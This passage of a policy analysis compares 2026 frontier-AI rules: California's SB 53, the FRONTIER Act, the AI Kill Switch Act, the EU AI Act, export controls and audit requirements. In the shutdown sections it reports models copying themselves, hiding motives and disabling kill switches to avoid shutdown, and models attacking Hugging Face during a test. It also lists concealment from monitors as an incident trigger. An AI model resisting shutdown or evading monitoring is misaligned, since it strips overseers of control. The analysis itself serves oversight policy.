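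Delaying a release can widen the gap between what a company has and what outsiders see. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally, and SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

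SB 53 still requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before it uses such a model "extensively" inside the company, but the statute does not define "extensively". The company also sends the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The value of these summaries depends on how often and how thoroughly the framework commits the company to assess that risk.

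The public will not see the summaries. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that companies publicly disclose their internal risk assessments, according to the California Assembly committee. The codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack limits access to officials with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from California's public records law. It also lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of weak points in a company's oversight would help an attacker. But it also prevents outside researchers from reading what a company found, even though they can read how it plans to manage internal risk.

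The FRONTIER Act would set up similar confidential reporting to the Commerce Department. A company would need the Under Secretary's agreement to change the three-month schedule, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. Outside assessors would also have to examine how the very largest developers use their models internally.

In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to internal deployment. The narrow reading is that it does not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should not apply to a company's purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. On this view, a company could run a powerful model privately for months without having to give anyone a risk assessment.

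The broad reading relies on recital 114, which calls on providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks across a model's entire lifecycle. Its supporters can also point out that the exception in recital 97 does not cover uses that are essential to providing a product. Using an unreleased model to write the code for a laboratory's next commercial product is arguably such a use.

The Code follows the broad reading. Its recitals treat development before market release as part of a model's lifecycle, and its rule on when a company may proceed covers development and use as well as sale. But the Code requires a full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market and at certain later points. During earlier development, companies can rely on lighter tests at points they choose. This gap in assessment is widest for models that a company never intends to sell.

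### The case for letting developers write the rules

Detailed safety rules for AI are hard to write because the technology keeps changing. In a post explaining its latest policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A statute that prescribed safeguards for the chatbots of 2023 would have been of little use for agents.

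Testing methods also become outdated, and a legislature would struggle even more than a developer to keep up. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

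Companies also developed this approach before governments did. The research institute GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law would formalise what many frontier developers already did and add financial penalties for breaking their commitments. On this account, the law mainly stops a company from quietly abandoning its framework when a competitor releases something better. In SB 53's findings, the legislature credits the major developers with publishing frameworks voluntarily, but adds that not all of them report consistently enough to protect the public.

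### The case against, and Anthropic's pause pledge

The obvious objections are that a company can fully comply with a weak framework and that it can rewrite a strong one. SB 53 allows any change as long as the company publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material modification, and no one has to accept the justification.

Anthropic provides the clearest example. Its original policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole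 industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the more ambitious industry-wide list alone.

Anthropic gave three reasons: its capability thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might not be able to achieve some of the higher-level safeguards. As an example of the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

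A conditional version of the pledge remains in an appendix, which PC Gamer's account leaves out. It covers models that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a significant lead in building them, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. But Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

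SB 53 probably didn't apply to dropping the pledge. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The voluntary policy is a separate document, so changing it did not by itself change what California can enforce. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises outside the statutory framework, where breaking them damages only its reputation. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if the company left such a promise on its website while ignoring it.

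Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish and explain the change, which it did the same day. The FRONTIER Act would have protected the pledge only if the regulator had made something like it a minimum requirement. The EU Code makes such a change harder, because its rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks has no exception for competition. A signatory could still loosen its definition of "acceptable", but it would have to explain this to the AI Office.

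The critics' main complaint is that people relied on the commitment Anthropic withdrew. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic for withdrawing it openly instead of silently breaking it, but argues that people had made important decisions based on it. Thezvi concludes that, because the company can change the new policy whenever it likes, the policy is a plan that rests on trust and contains no real commitments.

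The record of amendments gives this argument some support, since Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. An earlier change is more revealing. The version history from Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 review in which the company found that it had completed a round of safety tests three days late. The next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic explained that short deadlines led to rushed and worse testing. That is plausible, and a regulator might well have agreed, but the company did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

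Some amendments loosened the policy, but one in April 2026 tightened it by giving the trust that helps oversee Anthropic the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic's softer targets have also produced some results. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that, by the company's own assessment, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

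The arguments for and against flexibility conflict less than they seem to. Supporters mostly want flexibility about methods, such as which tests to run and how to isolate an agent, while critics mostly object to letting a company decide how much risk is too much and change that limit when it becomes expensive to keep. A law could let developers choose their methods while a public body sets the outcomes they must achieve. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could work like this if the regulator wrote them well. SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "very light-touch", leaves both methods and outcomes to the company.

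Anthropic paused in November even though it had dropped its promise to do so nine months earlier. Its policy had never prevented a voluntary pause, and an April amendment made explicit that the company remained free to stop whenever it thought fit. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Caution may therefore hurt a company less than the argument about competition implies, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing, but no state law required the pause, and under SB 53 the company can end it without asking anyone.

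## Who can order a model to be stopped or held back?

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have the means for a "full shutdown" in place before they began training one of the largest models. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and switching off every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models.

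Much of the opposition came from people who build on models whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone else could delete it. The final text partly met this objection by covering only copies the developer controlled. A developer could therefore have complied fully while stolen or downloaded copies kept running.

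SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, and in a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, CSIS judged that the idea had lost support. But on 23 July, members of the House introduced two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026, H.R. 9917), that would each let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop a model. Neither has passed, so no American official yet has a power designed for this purpose, while the European Commission has had one since August.

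### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The draft is time-stamped 13 July, before that disclosure, so the sponsors were probably already working on the bill.

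The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a laboratory's best model if the laboratory kept it entirely in-house. A company that only published weights for download would probably not be covered either. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

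Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model producing outputs, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for cases with credible evidence of danger. These include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, and moving the services that depend on it to an older version.

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That sounds like waiting for a disaster, but only the last of these four kinds of incident requires any damage:

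- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

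None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". The bill doesn't define structured testing, and it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies once a model has left the test environment and reached someone else's computers.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders and no standard of proof. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be automatically denied, though the company could still appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

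### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce and doesn't require an incident first. It covers any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and reaches development and internal use as well as release. An order could stop a model entirely, block certain users, or forbid its use until the company added a particular safeguard. The procedure has five steps:

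1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a "present or impending" one. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
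4. To continue, the Secretary must make a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new finding on current facts each time.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

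The timetable is tight for the government. If a company waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes all 30 days to decide, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. If it lapses, the Secretary can't issue a final order based on it and can't start again without materially different facts.

Companies have more reason to worry about the first 45 days. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, judges whether the Secretary's own evidence is adequate. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. The government could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks and let the order lapse without defending the decision to a judge.

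A final order could also come without a technical assessment. The Secretary must prepare one only if the department has published methods for judging such risks, and section 8 doesn't require the department to publish any.

Penalties would run up to $10 million per violation per day, with up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations. Companies would get some protection in return, because Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any such restriction imposed another way.

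### Government review before release

Pre-release review is meant to find dangers before outsiders can use a model, while an emergency order deals with a model that already looks dangerous. President Trump set up a voluntary form of pre-release review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

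The length of that period was disputed. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. TechTarget (2026) questions how voluntary the scheme will be in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies, since they might not want to be seen refusing.

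The American AI Security Act would make NSA review of covered models compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and it is before two House committees. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

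Both schemes are poorly suited to addressing loss of control. The executive order's tests concern cyber capabilities, and the Gottheimer–Lawler reviews would add chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A model's hacking skills affect whether it could break out of its developer's systems, but neither scheme calls for assessing whether it would try.

A text published by Senator Mark Warner's office in July (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to enable testing before public release. It would identify frontier models by how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, at tasks that pose serious risks. This avoids the weakness of computing thresholds, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

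### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company directly that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it could export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, and the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented.

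Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The restriction, issued hours earlier, applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to a press release in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Outsiders knew about the order mainly through Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published it. The cybersecurity site HEAL Security reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* that the order relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for interim controls on emerging technologies. Representative Sam Liccardo's 18 June letter to Commerce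 Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the order a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

The department then authorised release to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement altogether. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the episode lasted 18 days.

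The episode showed that the government could stop a model quickly without a specific law. But export controls restrict who receives a technology, so the letter's restrictions depended on users' nationality, not on how the models behaved. American staff at Anthropic could have kept using them internally. A rule about foreign users would have done very little against a model escaping from an American data centre.

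Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act appears to provide such a process, but its exclusivity clause may not prevent a repeat of what happened in June. The clause applies only when an action rests wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. The government cited national security in June, and a future Secretary could do the same. A company could argue in court that catastrophic risk was the real reason, but that would be hard to prove if the government kept its reasons secret.

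### The European Commission's powers

In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

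The Commission can restrict a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without having to show that 50 people might die. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can carry out the evaluation itself or through independent experts. Before the Commission acts, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding.

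The Commission's power under Article 93 suits a slow dispute better than an emergency, because the article sets no timetable and has no equivalent of a provisional order. The power also concerns the European market, so withdrawing a model from sale there wouldn't stop the developer from running it in California. Before acting against internal use, the Commission would have to establish that the Act covers it.

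### Does a shutdown still work after a model has spread?

The June episode is decent evidence that a company can switch off a hosted model. Users reach the model through servers the company manages, so the company can cut off every user at once. The episode is much weaker evidence that a company could switch off a model that has left those servers or that resists.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that developers and researchers have already caught models trying to avoid being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. Such attempts may fail, and a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run, which would make a runaway copy easier to find. Still, a shutdown capability has to be somewhere the model can't reach. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have this capability and would leave CISA to work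 out how to test it against a model that is trying to defeat it.

The table compares what each power could stop.

| Power | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending | A covered company's hosted model, after an incident | Models kept wholly in-house; downloaded copies |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Pending; sponsor reportedly rewriting the bill | Training, internal use and release | Copies held by people with no link to the developer |
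| American AI Security Act | Pending | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Models already released, until their next substantial modification |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Nothing; it offers the government early access | Companies that decline |
| Export controls | In force; the June 2026 requirement withdrawn | Access by foreign persons | Use by Americans in the United States |
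| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Sale in the EU | Use elsewhere; downloaded copies |

None of these powers can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because its orders would cover modified versions of a model and bind anyone who knowingly acted together with the developer. But they would not bind someone who downloaded the weights and had no contact with the developer. In practice, a government can intervene on an open model only before its weights are published, which is the best argument for compulsory review.

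Shutting a model down can also disrupt essential services, since a hospital or power company may depend on it by then. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider it when writing the rules. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention such disruption, though an order could be limited to particular uses.

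### Would officials know in time?

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the FRONTIER Act would let the government learn about many incidents but act only on large ones. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, while the Secretary could issue a stop order only if the danger reached the bill's thresholds for casualties or damage.

That criticism is about half right. The large event only has to be impending, so a small escape might be enough if it showed that the same model could soon cause much greater harm. But officials would have to predict that harm within days, largely from information that the company supplied. Outside assessors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would have such assessors.

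The Kill Switch Act would require less prediction. CISA would need to establish that a system had interfered with a shutdown instruction or hidden something from its monitors, which investigators can often do from logs. This trigger is better suited to loss of control, although the bill's exclusion for testing removes many of the cases where it would be useful.

### The argument about licensing

A stop power lets a company proceed unless an official objects, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait until an official agrees. Of the pending bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to licensing, although it would count the government's failure to respond by the deadline as agreement.

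Critics of licensing worry about delay. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026), in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even the voluntary 30-day window could hold up new capabilities for businesses that rely on other companies' models. Compulsory review could also delay safety fixes large enough to count as substantial modifications. Gottheimer replies, in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, that the reviews are meant to make deployment safe, not to stop it. Sixty days is a modest delay for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. But developers may proceed if the NSA misses its deadline, so the reviews protect the public only if the NSA has enough staff to finish them. A government that wanted to avoid the work could also let the time run out.

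Another objection is that licensing concentrates power. An official who can hold back one company's model gives its competitors an advantage, and large companies can afford a review more easily than small ones. High thresholds reduce the burden on small companies, but the official still has influence over the large ones. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

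The most serious worry is political misuse of stop orders as well as licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. The bill would provide real safeguards by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress within three days, and publication of final orders. Provisional orders, which a government could most easily abuse, would go to Congress but wouldn't have to be published.

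Refusing to create such a power doesn't prevent misuse, however. In June the government stopped two models under a law that Congress wrote for other purposes, and it didn't publish the order. A purpose-built statute with deadlines and court review would be harder to abuse than that law, provided its exclusivity clause held. It would help less if a government wanted fast progress and ignored a warning. Neither of the July bills would require a secretary to issue an order, even if the company's own assessors had asked for one.

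## Which rules require an outside audit, and against what standard?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The auditor will check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. The pending FRONTIER Act would have licensed assessors evaluate that too, though only at the very largest companies, by judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe.

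### Compliance, adequacy and model behaviour

People use the word "audit" for three different kinds of check. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, mostly from records and interviews. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which requires a standard for "enough". A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and its results can be used as evidence in the other two.

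A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks. Its staff run the test, the model completes 40 per cent, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor would read the test records and find nothing wrong. An adequacy assessor would ask whether half is a sensible limit and whether the tasks resemble real attacks. An outside evaluator might repeat the test with better software tools and find that the model completes 70 per cent. In that case, the company would have followed its framework and still released a model over its limit.

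### Illinois's annual audit

Drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required independent audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from both. The two laws now rely on disclosure. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and report how far outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outsiders could probably comply by saying so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls Illinois' audit requirement its most significant departure from the other two states' laws.

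The Illinois House passed SB 315, which contains the audit duty, by 110 votes to 0 on 27 May 2026 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers made these changes in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others.

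Illinois law requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The law bans financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and payment that depends on the audit's result.

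The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports on:

- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the company could improve
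- its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The law doesn't penalize a bad audit result. But a company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a critical report could give the state's attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case.

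The audit required by the Illinois Act covers only compliance with section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, outside the audit's scope, but an auditor may still come across an unreported incident because the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Oddly, the Act lets companies comply by following an equivalent federal regime only if that regime's audits, unlike the Act's own, cover incident reporting.

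State officials have no clear right to the full report either. The company sends them the redacted version, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, but doesn't require the company to give them one.

The first audits under the Illinois Act may not find much. The framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor hired that day would have no history of compliance with the Act to examine. The Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the first audit.

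The part of the framework most relevant to loss of control covers internal use and must address models that circumvent oversight. The auditor has to check that the company wrote this part and followed it, which is easier if the company made a specific promise, such as to review an agent's logs daily.

### California regulates the auditors first

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria must cover technical competence, methods and independence. The law explicitly says that no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence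 Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to finish the criteria. The law does not require it to have designated any organisations by then, although some press coverage describes the date as the state's deadline for certifying them. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day, so its first auditors will probably not have a Californian designation.

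SB 813 was originally a much more ambitious bill. Under early drafts reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies with the power to certify models as safe and to withdraw certificates. Each body would have needed a plan for reducing specific dangers, including model autonomy and exfiltration, which are close to what other laws call loss of control. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have had a complete defence. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

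The bill then moved away from judging safety. A version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a type of audit. The final law defines an audit only as a check of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, though a designated organisation must still have expertise in assessing risk. Little remains of the bill's protection from lawsuits, since a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is better for people injured by a model, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

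The companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors, and people who offer or conduct AI audits must register and meet related requirements, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, from the law firm Wiley. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in 2025 that the purpose was to give the state a way to identify reliable auditors if a future law required audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

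Virginia appears to have enacted a law on independent verification organisations before SB 813, which McNerney's office describes as the first law of its kind in the nation. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) lists the Virginia bill as enacted on 8 April.

### Outside testing in Europe

European rules put more weight on testing the models. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

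The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule when outside scrutiny would be most valuable. The Code separately requires companies to review whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have followed them, but companies can do this review themselves.

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model directly, either to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine. No American law in force gives officials a comparable right. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model, though, so one could go on sale without any official having tested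 it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce these commitments in court. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

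An external auditor who examines internal controls is closest to a compliance auditor. The accord's practical value will depend on what the companies let the auditor see and publish. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect, because a company that announces an audit and then doesn't hold one may have misled the public.

### Three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House FRONTIER Act sorts frontier developers into tiers by their finances over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. A developer must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier.

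| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

The revenue test could exempt the developer of the world's most capable model from an adequacy assessment. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would need only a compliance audit.

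The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois version. Unlike the Illinois auditor, this one checks only compliance with the company's framework, but it can also see records and systems and speak to staff. The audit clause gives officials only a redacted report, but under a general rule elsewhere in the bill, the Under Secretary for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy of anything a company redacts.

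The adequacy assessment is the bigger innovation. The Under Secretary would license independent verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The organisation would examine the company's internal use of models as well as public releases, in a repeating cycle:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections.
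2. The company has 14 days to tell the organisation what it has done or intends to do about them.
3. The organisation has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier finding, the organisation must file a supplementary report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident.

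The 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce starts when the assessing organisation determines that such a risk exists. An organisation that reached this determination three weeks after first seeing worrying evidence would still be on time if it referred the risk within the next 72 hours.

If the danger is serious but not imminent, a company must respond to the recommended corrections, but no clause in the bill plainly requires it to carry them out. It could be fined for refusing access or misleading the Under Secretary, but it could apparently comply by replying honestly that it planned to do nothing. The main pressure to make the corrections would be embarrassment, though the Under Secretary might be able to require them through the regulations, which must include provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

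The assessments would also take time to start. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies then have a year from when the first organisation with capacity to take on the work is licensed. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

An auditor checking compliance can use the company's own framework as the standard, but someone assessing whether safeguards are adequate needs an external standard. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

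The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose a model's anticipated benefits are worth $10 billion, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. If the assessor simply multiplies the damage by its probability, p, the benefits outweigh the risk when:

p × $1,000 billion < $10 billion, so p < 1%

The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, so the assessor must estimate that chance. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to base the estimate on, and tests are of limited help because a model may behave differently outside them.

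Changing the assumptions changes the limit dramatically.

| Anticipated benefits (invented) | Damage from a catastrophe (invented) | Highest tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | Any, including certainty |

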